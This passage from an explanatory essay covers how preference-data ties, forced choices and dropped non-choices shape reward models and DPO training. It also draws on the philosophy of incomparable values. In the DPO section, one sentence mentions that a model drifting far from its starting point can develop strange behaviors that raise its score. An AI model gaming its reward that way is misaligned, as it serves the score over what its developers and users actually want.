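Liu, Ge and Zhu derived this shrinkage for the Rao-Kupper model and base their case against forced choices on it. The shrinkage can never exceed ln((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.53 in this example. That limit is little help when the true gap is only 0.27, but the shrinkage matters less for responses that are many points apart.

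### Why Davidson's formula can differ from dropping

For a single pair, Davidson's formula gives the same gap as dropping the non-choices, because ν can take whatever value fits that pair's ties. In real datasets, thousands of pairs usually share one ν. Suppose another 100 annotators compare responses C and D, with 48 preferring C, 32 preferring D and 20 declining. Those who chose again split 60 to 40, so dropping the non-choices gives both pairs a gap of 0.41. Fitting Davidson's formula to both pairs at once gives ν = 1.10, with a gap of 0.31 for A and B and 0.50 for C and D.

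The gaps change because ν is too low for the first pair and too high for the second. The first pair has more ties than ν predicts, so the best fit moves its scores closer together to make ties more likely. The second has fewer, so the fit moves its scores apart. Butler and Whelan explain that the best fit must match both the total number of ties and each competitor's points, with a tie worth half a point. A pair's tie rate therefore affects the estimated gap between its scores.

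That helps if annotators decline because two responses are similar in quality, but it is misleading if they decline for another reason, such as being unwilling to rank candor against gentleness. Sports have the same problem. Butler and Whelan mention research showing that some chess players draw more often than others, even after accounting for their opponents' strength, and describe a version of Davidson's formula with a separate tie parameter for each player. For AI responses, the parameter could depend on the prompt. If it could vary freely from pair to pair, though, the gaps would be the same as if researchers had dropped the ties.

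### What happens to a deleted pair

When only one annotator judges each pair, dropping a non-choice deletes the pair. A rule can also delete pairs that several annotators judged, as when NVIDIA removed every sample with a "neither" answer. In the example, such a rule would delete the 30 votes for A and the 20 for B along with the 50 non-choices.

For ordinary competitors such as sports teams, the formula may not give a single answer. Butler and Whelan show that if no chain of wins connects two teams in either direction, any probability from 0 to 1 that one beats the other fits the data equally well.

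A reward model can score any response, because it calculates the score from the text instead of storing a separate number for each response. Suppose A is the candid advice about the father's house, B is the gentle advice, and researchers delete the pair. In the remaining pairs, about friends' novels and failed job interviews, the gentler response wins 77 percent of the time. A reward model that learned little besides this pattern would score B 1.2 points higher than A. It would do so whatever the people who compared A and B had preferred, and in this example more of them preferred A.

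In their study of annotators' discretion, Buyl and colleagues count a reward model as preferring whichever response it scores higher. It would be indifferent only if the two scores were exactly equal, which is unlikely for two different texts. It matters more whether the score gaps are small enough to ignore on pairs that people would call ties.

Chen and colleagues tested this with DPO, the method Meta used to train Llama 3 directly on comparisons. The reward gap in DPO depends on how much training has raised the probability of one response relative to the other. The researchers had a model write 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence, then scored them with BLEURT, a program that compares translations with a human reference. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations of a sentence formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, giving about 16,000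 pairs of each kind. The table shows the reward gaps on new pairs built the same way from other sentences.

| Training data and formula | Average gap on clear pairs | Gap on tied pairs (average ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only, standard formula | 8.2 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Clear pairs plus tied pairs with a forced winner, standard formula | 2.4 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Clear and tied pairs, Rao-Kupper formula | 2.9 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
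| Clear and tied pairs, Davidson formula | 4.6 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

An average near zero on tied pairs means only that the gaps favored the two sides about equally. When the model was trained only on clear pairs, a gap of 13 points in either direction was not unusual, which corresponds to a predicted preference of more than 99.999 percent. Chen and colleagues found that this model gave most tied pairs a probability close to 0 or 1, a strong preference between translations that were about equally good. Even picking a winner by a tiny difference in BLEURT score produced much smaller gaps than deleting the ties did.

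The experiment probably exaggerates what happens with human comparisons. Each clear pair consisted of the best and worst of 32 translations, so the model was trained only on extreme differences. Most companies' datasets also contain many moderate preferences.

### Does training on ties make a better assistant?

Smaller gaps on tied pairs did not necessarily produce better translations. When Chen and colleagues added tied pairs with forced winners to ordinary DPO, performance fell. It also fell on French-to-English translation and on summaries of Reddit posts. For the summaries, they measured the gap in each pair with a model they had already trained with DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest gap for each post as a tie, which gave about 14,000 ties. The best systems on all three tasks had trained only on clear pairs, which supports the common practice of leaving ties out.

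The two formulas with a tie outcome avoided this loss. Models trained with them performed about as well as the best ones trained on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the starting model. In DPO, training on a tied pair discourages changes to the relative probability of the two responses, so ties limit how far the model moves from its starting point. Developers generally want this, because a model that moves far can develop strange behaviors that raise its score.

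The new formulas also made it easier to tell ties from clear preferences. On new translation pairs classified with the Rao-Kupper formula, a model trained only on clear pairs recognized 87.1 percent of the clear pairs but only 33.1 percent of the ties. A model trained on both kinds with that formula recognized 74.5 percent of the clear pairs and 71.7 percent of the ties. Chen and colleagues had set the tie parameters by assuming that people would call two equally good responses a tie half the time. The experiment couldn't test that assumption because a program had chosen all the ties.

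Liu, Ge and Zhu found a larger benefit, but with weaker evidence. Training data that people had labelled as ties were scarce and expensive to collect, so they asked two language models whether pairs in Anthropic's public dataset were "equally good". Llama 3 labelled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. Both models had the same instructions, so the fourfold difference suggests that the labels depend heavily on which model is used. Anthropic had also already removed the comparisons in which people expressed the weakest preferences.

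The researchers trained one assistant with ordinary DPO and another with the Rao-Kupper formula, varying the share of ties in the data. The Rao-Kupper assistant won more often as the share rose, and its advantage was clearest when all the training pairs were ties. In that case, ordinary DPO learned only from winners that a language model considered arbitrary, so the result shows mainly that such winners do harm, not that ties are worth adding to a normal dataset. The language models that judged the assistants could also call a tie, and the researchers left those verdicts out of the win rates.

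Their other experiment didn't need labeled ties. If forced choices shrink the gap as the formula predicts, researchers can correct for this during training. With θ set to 5, the correction raised a very small model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 53.3 to 60.4 percent. A larger model trained with the correction won 55.8 percent of decided comparisons against one trained with ordinary DPO when Llama 3 was the judge, and 53.7 percent when Qwen2 was. The correction assumes that annotators without a preference choose at random, so it can't undo the effect of a rule about length.

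### What half votes add

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, argue that a separate tie formula is unnecessary because a reward model has to capture which responses people like, not predict how often they will call a tie. Giving ties a soft label of 0.5 requires no extra parameter, and the same approach works for finer scales, with labels such as 0.8 for a slight preference.

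Their theory rests on the assumption that the average label equals the share of the whole population that prefers A, whichever response format annotators use. They call this the wisdom of the crowd. In the 100-annotator example, half votes and random forced choices both average 0.55. The researchers prove that two formats with the same average have the same expected loss, so with unlimited data both would produce the same reward model. With limited data, the format with ties has an advantage because its labels are less noisy. If forced annotators follow a rule instead of picking at random, the average shifts to 0.80 or 0.30 and the assumption fails.

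The test used simulated annotators. A large reward model estimated what share of people would prefer each response, and a program turned these estimates into answers on scales with two, three or five options. Two small reward models then trained on the answers. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

| Answers available | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 76.7% | 82.4% |
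| A, B or tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact estimated share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie option improved accuracy by more than 3 points, but the simulated annotators were much more consistent than real ones. If the large model estimated that 55 percent of people would prefer A, the program answered "tie" 90 percent of the time, "A" 10 percent of the time, and never "B". In the 100-annotator example, which has the same average, 20 people still choose B. Counting ties as half votes reduces the random variation in the labels by about half in that example, compared with 91 percent in the simulation. A tie option would therefore probably improve accuracy less with real annotators than these results suggest.

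A second experiment kept the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied how many were ties. The loss in the next table measures how far the model's predicted probabilities were from the estimated shares, so lower is better.

| Share of ties | Llama accuracy on RewardBench | Llama loss | Gemma accuracy on RewardBench | Gemma loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 1.04 | 83.2% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 0.33 | 84.9% | 0.60 |
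| 50% | 75.5% | 0.42 | 82.8% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 0.53 | 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 0.69 | 49.3% | 0.69 |

Accuracy changed little when ties made up as much as 75 percent of the data, and most of the changes are small enough to be chance. Ties had a large effect on the loss, however. Without ties, Gemma usually ranked responses correctly but was far too confident, and making a quarter of the data ties removed most of that error. This agrees with the huge gaps that Chen and colleagues found after training only on clear pairs. When all the pairs were ties, the models could fit the data by giving every response the same score, so they learned nothing about quality.

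In this experiment, ties replaced clear comparisons. It didn't test whether someone who has already collected both should keep the ties alongside the same clear comparisons or discard them. Liu, Pan and colleagues expect discarding them to do worse, since it leaves less data.

### Ties and disagreement can produce the same score

A reward gap of 0.20 can come from 30 people who prefer A, 20 who prefer B and 50 who call a tie, or from 55 who strongly prefer A and 45 who strongly prefer B. A developer might be happy for the assistant to give either response in the first case, but want it to ask what the user needs in the second.

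Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several human judgments per pair. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs and could call a tie. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, the researchers inferred preferences from differences in helpfulness ratings. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. Most of these disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, rather than annotator error.

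The researchers trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called ties, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority verdicts gave its favored response an average probability of 66 percent, compared with 79 percent when annotators agreed on a winner. Training on every annotator's answer lowered these figures to 58 and 67 percent. The averages can't fall below 50 percent because the researchers used the probability of whichever response the model scored higher. Reward models therefore tend to show smaller gaps on agreed ties, but they still favor one response.

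Reward models that give each response a single score did worse at recognizing disagreement. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the gap between the two scores was smaller for pairs that strongly divided annotators than for pairs on which they agreed. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divisive pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing would give 0.50, and these models got 0.40 to 0.49, so a small gap was not a sign that people disagreed.

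The researchers then trained models to predict each response's average score and how much people's scores vary. The formula counts a difference of less than 0.5 between a person's scores for A and B as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger difference as a significant preference. Training fits the predicted share of each answer to its actual share among annotators' answers, so 30, 20 and 50 stay separate instead of being combined into 0.55.

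These models identified divisive pairs with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicted how many annotators would give each helpfulness rating, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are only moderately better than guessing, but the first version predicted preferences as well as the ordinary reward models did. So if a company has paid for several judgments of each pair, keeping the distribution of answers seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, from February 2026, presents a more general probabilistic reward model and shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case of it.

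### Testing reward models on equally good answers

Most tests of reward models contain only pairs with a known winner. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) added a set of 102 questions with several correct answers. One asks for a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score all seven correct answers above any wrong one, without strongly favoring red over green.

The score for this set depends on whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap between the lowest correct answer and the highest wrong one is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct ones. Suppose a model gives red 5.0, violet 4.2 and brown 3.0, with the other colors of the rainbow between red and violet. It passes, because violet leads brown by 1.2 and red leads violet by only 0.8. The test therefore allows arbitrary preferences among correct answers,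 as long as correctness matters more. But a gap of 0.8 still predicts that 69 percent of people would prefer "red" to "violet", and reinforcement learning could make the assistant say "red" nearly every time.

Models can do well on the set without training on ties. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used only the standard Bradley-Terry loss. Its 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1 scored 81.2, and its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 34.0. The smaller models in the series generally did worse, so some of the arbitrary preferences may come from a limited grasp of the answers rather than from how ties were treated.

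The same project gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after checks by people and language models. Many of the 14 million discarded pairs appeared to have the wrong winner. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs and added them to the training data. The model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, and its score on the questions with several correct answers rose from 81.2 to 83.9.

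Those discards were probably mistakes rather than ties or skipped tasks, because swapping the responses in a real tie would only replace one arbitrary winner with another. The gain was possible because the checks showed what was wrong with each label, whereas non-choices are often deleted without a recorded reason.

Researchers who use RewardBench 2 sometimes leave out its ties as well. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excluded all 102 tie questions because they didn't fit its evaluation method, and tested on the benchmark's other categories, where each question has one correct response and three wrong ones.

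### When dropping is harmless

Dropping individual non-choices does little damage if researchers only need to know which response people prefer. In the 100-annotator example, A stays ahead if researchers drop the 50 non-choices or split those annotators' votes, and it usually stays ahead if they make those annotators pick at random. Researchers only need the order of the responses to choose the best of several.

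If the size of the gap matters too, dropping works when the people who declined would split in the same proportion as those who chose. If the 50 who declined had to choose and split 30 to 20 for A, all 100 annotators would divide 60 to 40, and the gap of 0.41 would be right. If they instead favored B by 40 to 10, the total would be 40 for A and 60 for B. Dropping them would still give a gap of 0.41 in favor of A, when it should be 0.41 in favor of B. This could happen if people who recognize a subtle problem with A are also more cautious about judging.

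Deleting whole pairs is safest when they are scattered across many subjects and similar pairs remain. Deleting a near-tie between two summaries of a news article does little harm if the reward model can still learn what people value from thousands of other summaries. Deletion is riskier when non-choices cluster around one kind of question, such as whether to comfort someone or tell them the truth. The reward model then has to score those responses using what it learned from other kinds of questions, which may leave out much of what people value in these cases.

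Developers can check for this even if they don't want to train on ties. They can keep some of the pairs they would have deleted, score them with the finished reward model, and see how large the score gaps are and whether they consistently favor one kind of response. If the gentler answer scores several points higher in nearly every pair that annotators declined to judge, the reward model has a preference that those annotators did not give it.

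## Can the published data distinguish a refusal to compare from a tie?

The data that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have described can't distinguish a refusal to compare from a tie. An annotator who refused to rank two responses had to give an answer that also meant something else, such as a tie, confusion or a slight preference. The companies deleted many of those answers before training. Philosophers separate a refusal from a tie by making one option slightly better and asking again. The companies' papers on these datasets don't report trying this test, although Anthropic and Meta gathered some of the answers it requires.

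### Refusing to price a friendship

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some goods are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. His argument about friendship and money starts from the observation that most people would refuse money to give up a friend and would resent the offer. According to Chang's *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (2001), Raz thought these reactions were part of being a friend.

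Raz then asked what such people must believe. They can't think that the friendship is worth less than the money, or exactly as much. If they thought it was worth more, they should be happy to buy a friend, and they aren't, so they must believe that the two are incomparable. Raz concluded that people who reject this view are incapable of having friends, though they make no mistake in choosing money. He was talking only about direct exchanges, since many people move away from their friends for a better-paid job.

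Chang objects that someone can think a friendship is worth more than a dollar and still be a friend. Incomparability is also symmetric, so believing in it can't express a special regard for friendship. People who refuse the money may rank friendship far above it. They could also rank avoiding such trades first, friendship second and money third, which would explain why they neither sell friends nor buy them.

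If Chang is right, an annotator can refuse to rank two answers and still believe one is better. An annotator may decline to compare the candid and the gentle advice about the father's house because they think a stranger paid by the task shouldn't decide such things, even though they are privately sure that candor is better. Another annotator who thought hard about it and found no ranking would want the same button.

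### The small-improvement test

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Chang calls such things "on a par" and gives the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo as an example.

The case for parity begins with the small-improvement test, which Raz had used as a sign of incomparability. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) illustrates the test with dessert. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Then someone improves the pie by adding whipped cream. If the two had been equally tasty, the improved pie would have to taste better than the sorbet, so if it doesn't, they weren't equally tasty.

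The same test applies to the dying-parent pair. Suppose an annotator declines to rank the candid response, A, and the gentle response, B. Researchers then write A+, which is A with clearer wording for the opening of the conversation, and the annotator agrees that A+ is better than A. If A and B were tied, the annotator should now prefer A+ to B. An annotator who still declines to rank A+ and B was not reporting a tie the first time.

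The improvement has to be noticeable and relevant to what the annotator is judging, but it shouldn't change the conflict between A and B. If researchers made the candid response, A, much more comforting, the annotator might choose it because it now had B's main advantage. Asking annotators to compare the improved version, A+, with A also helps check their effort, because someone who clicks "tie" to save time will probably do so there too.

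Passing the test rules out an exact tie, but it doesn't prove that two responses are incomparable or on a par. An annotator without medical training may be unable to choose between two answers about drug doses, even after someone fixes a clumsy sentence in one of them. The annotator would have to explain whether they didn't know which answer was better or refused to rank them.

It can't separate Raz's view from Chang's either. Chang uses a second argument to do that. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the one before, until the last has almost no talent. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so they are comparable. She argues that one small change in a single respect shouldn't make two things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps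 and Chains*, replies that the argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". Many small steps can add up to a real change, as when someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time.

Annotators who agreed with either Raz or Chang would decline to rank A and B, so a labeling interface could offer both groups the same answer, "can't rank these".

### Why one score per response can't record the result

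If a reward model gives A and B the same score, and gives A+ a higher score than A, then A+ also scores higher than B. Rabinowicz makes the general point in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* that when items are incommensurable, giving each one a single number cannot represent their order.

Forced choices have the same problem. Suppose 100 people judge each of three pairs, and those who can't rank candor against gentleness pick at random. The last column shows the Bradley-Terry model's predictions after researchers fit its scores to all 300 choices.

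| Pair | Actual choices | Prediction from the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 50% prefer A | 36% prefer A |
| A+ or A | 95% prefer A+ | 81% prefer A+ |
| A+ or B | 55% prefer A+ | 69% prefer A+ |

The scores put B between A and A+. They turn an even split between A and B into a clear preference for B, and underestimate how many people see that A+ improves on A. But researchers can't tell from these totals whether anyone refused to rank, because a small improvement to A would also change few minds about B if half the group firmly favored candor and the other half firmly favored gentleness. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need repeated answers from the same person.

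A model with a tie threshold can explain why a person sees no winner between A and B, and still sees none after one improvement turns A into A+, even though they prefer A+ to A. Suppose the person sees no winner whenever two scores are less than 1 apart, and A scores −0.6, B scores 0 and A+ scores 0.6. Then A+ beats A by 1.2, but A and A+ are each only 0.6 from B, so the person sees no winner between B and either version.

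If researchers improve B as well, this no longer works. Suppose B+ clearly beats B, but the annotator still won't rank either gentle response against either candid one. The scores must satisfy

(A+ − B) + (B+ − A) = (A+ − A) + (B+ − B).

Both gaps on the right are more than 1, so the total is more than 2, and at least one gap on the left must also be more than 1. The model therefore predicts a winner in a pair that the annotator won't rank.

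Giving each response a range of scores doesn't help. If one response beats another only when its whole range is higher, A+ can overlap with B only if B's range reaches higher than A's, and B+ can overlap with A only if the reverse is true. The two overlaps therefore can't both occur. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues more generally that ranges of value are incompatible with parity.

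### What the companies recorded

For each project, the table shows how an annotator could have answered if they had been given the dying-parent pair and refused to rank it. It leaves out skips and flags, which produce no comparison.

| Project | Closest available answer | What training would have used | Who else would have given that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017 | "Can't tell" | Nothing | Someone confused by the clips |
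| OpenAI's WebGPT | "Equally good" | A soft label of 0.5 | Someone who saw a tie |
| InstructGPT | The same rank for both | Nothing from this pair | Someone who saw a tie |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | The small A or the small B | Nothing | Someone with a tiny preference, or who disliked both |
| Llama 2 | A choice marked "negligibly better / unsure" | A win | Someone with a tiny preference, or in doubt |
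| NVIDIA's HelpSteer comparisons | "Slightly better" for the shorter response | A slight win, unless other annotators disagreed | Someone with a slight preference, or who saw a tie |

Only Christiano and colleagues' 2017 project used the word "incomparable", but they didn't keep those pairs, so no one can examine them now. InstructGPT's evaluation rule for unlike harms called for a tie when it was unclear which was worse, so a tie could mean either that the harms were equally bad or that the annotator couldn't tell.

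Rankings such as InstructGPT's can't record the result of a small-improvement test. An annotator who ranks A+ above A and gives B the same rank as A has also put B below A+. The list has no position for a response that the annotator won't rank against either A or A+. NVIDIA's separate helpfulness ratings have the same limitation.

Comparisons that include edited responses come closer to the test. Anthropic's late comparisons pair an edited response (A+) with its original (A), but Anthropic collected them in place of the annotator's judgment between A and B. Meta's three-way rankings for Llama 3 include all three texts, but the annotator had already chosen a winner before editing, and Meta dropped the weak preferences. Meta could have run the test by asking annotators who had barely preferred one response to compare the rejected response with the edited one.

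A dataset of separate comparisons with a tie option could contain the pattern by chance, if one annotator compared the same response with both a better and a worse version of another response. HelpSteer2 can't contain it, because the pattern requires three responses to a prompt and HelpSteer2 has only two.

### If the annotator is ignorant, or "better" is vague

Some philosophers think that when two things seem incomparable, we just don't know how they compare. Donald Regan, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), argued that if any two things are described in enough detail, either one is better or they are exactly equal. If he is right, a refusal to rank is a kind of "unsure" answer. More time, discussion or expertise might help the annotator decide, and a hesitant choice could still be worth keeping.

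Chang replies that people can know everything relevant and still find neither option better. You are the best judge of which of two desserts tastes better to you, for example, and you may still find that neither does. *The Possibility of Parity* gives a harder example, in which a hiring committee has studied everything two philosophers have written and concludes from this evidence that neither shows more talent.

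An annotator with a few minutes per pair is less able to judge than the committee, so ignorance is a better explanation for many labels than for Chang's examples. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation when annotators report what they would want for themselves, as they did in Meta's 2025 collection from five countries.

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, offers another explanation. He compares an adventurous career with a secure one whose salary can vary. The secure career is better if its salary is very high and worse if it is very low, but in between there is no clear answer. Raz would say that in this middle range it is false that either career is better. Broome thinks it is neither true nor false, just as it can be neither true nor false that an orange-red patch is red.

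Broome's original argument used what he called the collapsing principle, which says that if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better. Someone who had to give a prize to one of them would have no reason to hesitate over giving it to A. Under this principle, any range of salaries where neither career is better would need sharp boundaries, so one tiny raise could take the secure career from definitely not better to better, which Broome found implausible.

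He has since accepted a counterexample from Luke Elson and no longer thinks the principle is always true, as he explains in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022). He still argues that vagueness is the better explanation. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends the same view without relying on the principle.

If Broome is right, forced choices do less damage. "Better advice" would have several acceptable precise meanings, some giving more weight to honesty and others to comfort. Annotators who had to choose might each settle on one, and the share who chose A would roughly reflect how many of those meanings favor A. That share should rise gradually as A improves, which a reward gap can represent. A company could also choose one meaning, for example by telling annotators to put honesty first, without contradicting any fact about which response is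 better.

Chang doubts that a rule can settle such cases. In the same book, she argues that people can fully settle whether a balding man counts as bald by stipulating an answer, but someone who arbitrarily declares banking a better career than interior design still has to wonder whether it is. By that reasoning, NVIDIA's rule of preferring the shorter of two tied responses would produce a label for the dying-parent pair without answering the woman's question.

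### Does an assistant need more than a ranking?

A developer could accept all this and still say that nothing necessary has been lost. The woman is waiting for advice, the assistant has to send something, and a ranking is enough to pick a response. The economist Amartya Sen's account of rational choice gives this some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen requires only that people choose an option that isn't worse than any other, so either response would be justified.

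Scores also prevent inconsistency. In his 2022 chapter, Broome adapts Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in occupied France who must choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French in Britain. On the first day, the student turns down a fairly safe route to Britain and stays. The next day, he takes a more dangerous route. Neither decision seems wrong, but he ends up taking a worse route than the one he turned down. An assistant that treated unranked answers as interchangeable could give equally inconsistent advice over several conversations. With fixed scores, any answer that scores higher than the safer route also scores higher than the more dangerous one.

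But Sen's rule permits either response, and a reward model that scores the two differently can't represent that. Reinforcement learning can then turn a small difference in score into a strong tendency to give one kind of advice. A developer who wants the consistency of a fixed ranking could choose the ranking openly, instead of letting it depend on how annotators broke ties.

The objection to scores is stronger if the assistant has alternatives to picking a side. It could ask the woman how lucid her father is, explain both options, or say that the decision is hers. Buyl and colleagues point out that a choice between two responses doesn't capture the annotator's reasons or how they balanced conflicting principles. If many people refuse to rank A and B, a score that favors A misstates what they value, and the deleted refusals might have shown developers where asking a question would serve users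 better than picking a side.

Developers have a good answer to part of this, which is that annotators can also compare A and B with a response that asks a question. If they prefer it to both, an ordinary score can record that. The problem may then be the responses on offer rather than the scoring. But someone still has to notice that a third response is needed, and a record of refusals would help.

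The loss also seems small for preference data as a whole. Most comparisons are about code, facts, summaries and the like, where annotators who can't choose are usually tired, short of time or looking at two similar answers. Even in the safety data that Buyl and colleagues examined, principles conflicted in only a minority of pairs, and many annotators would have ranked those without much trouble. But NVIDIA's flags removed many of the prompts most likely to make annotators refuse to compare, so a low refusal rate in its data would be weak evidence that users rarely ask such questions. Refusals may also be concentrated in a few subjects, such as illness and family conflict, where they could make up a large share of the non-choices.

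Chang cites experiments by Messerli and Reuter as evidence that people do make the judgments in the small-improvement test, but the experiments don't show how often annotators would make them. A company could find out by taking a few hundred pairs that annotators had called ties, improving each response slightly, and having the same people compare all the versions. It could then ask those who still declined to choose whether they couldn't tell which response was better or thought neither was.
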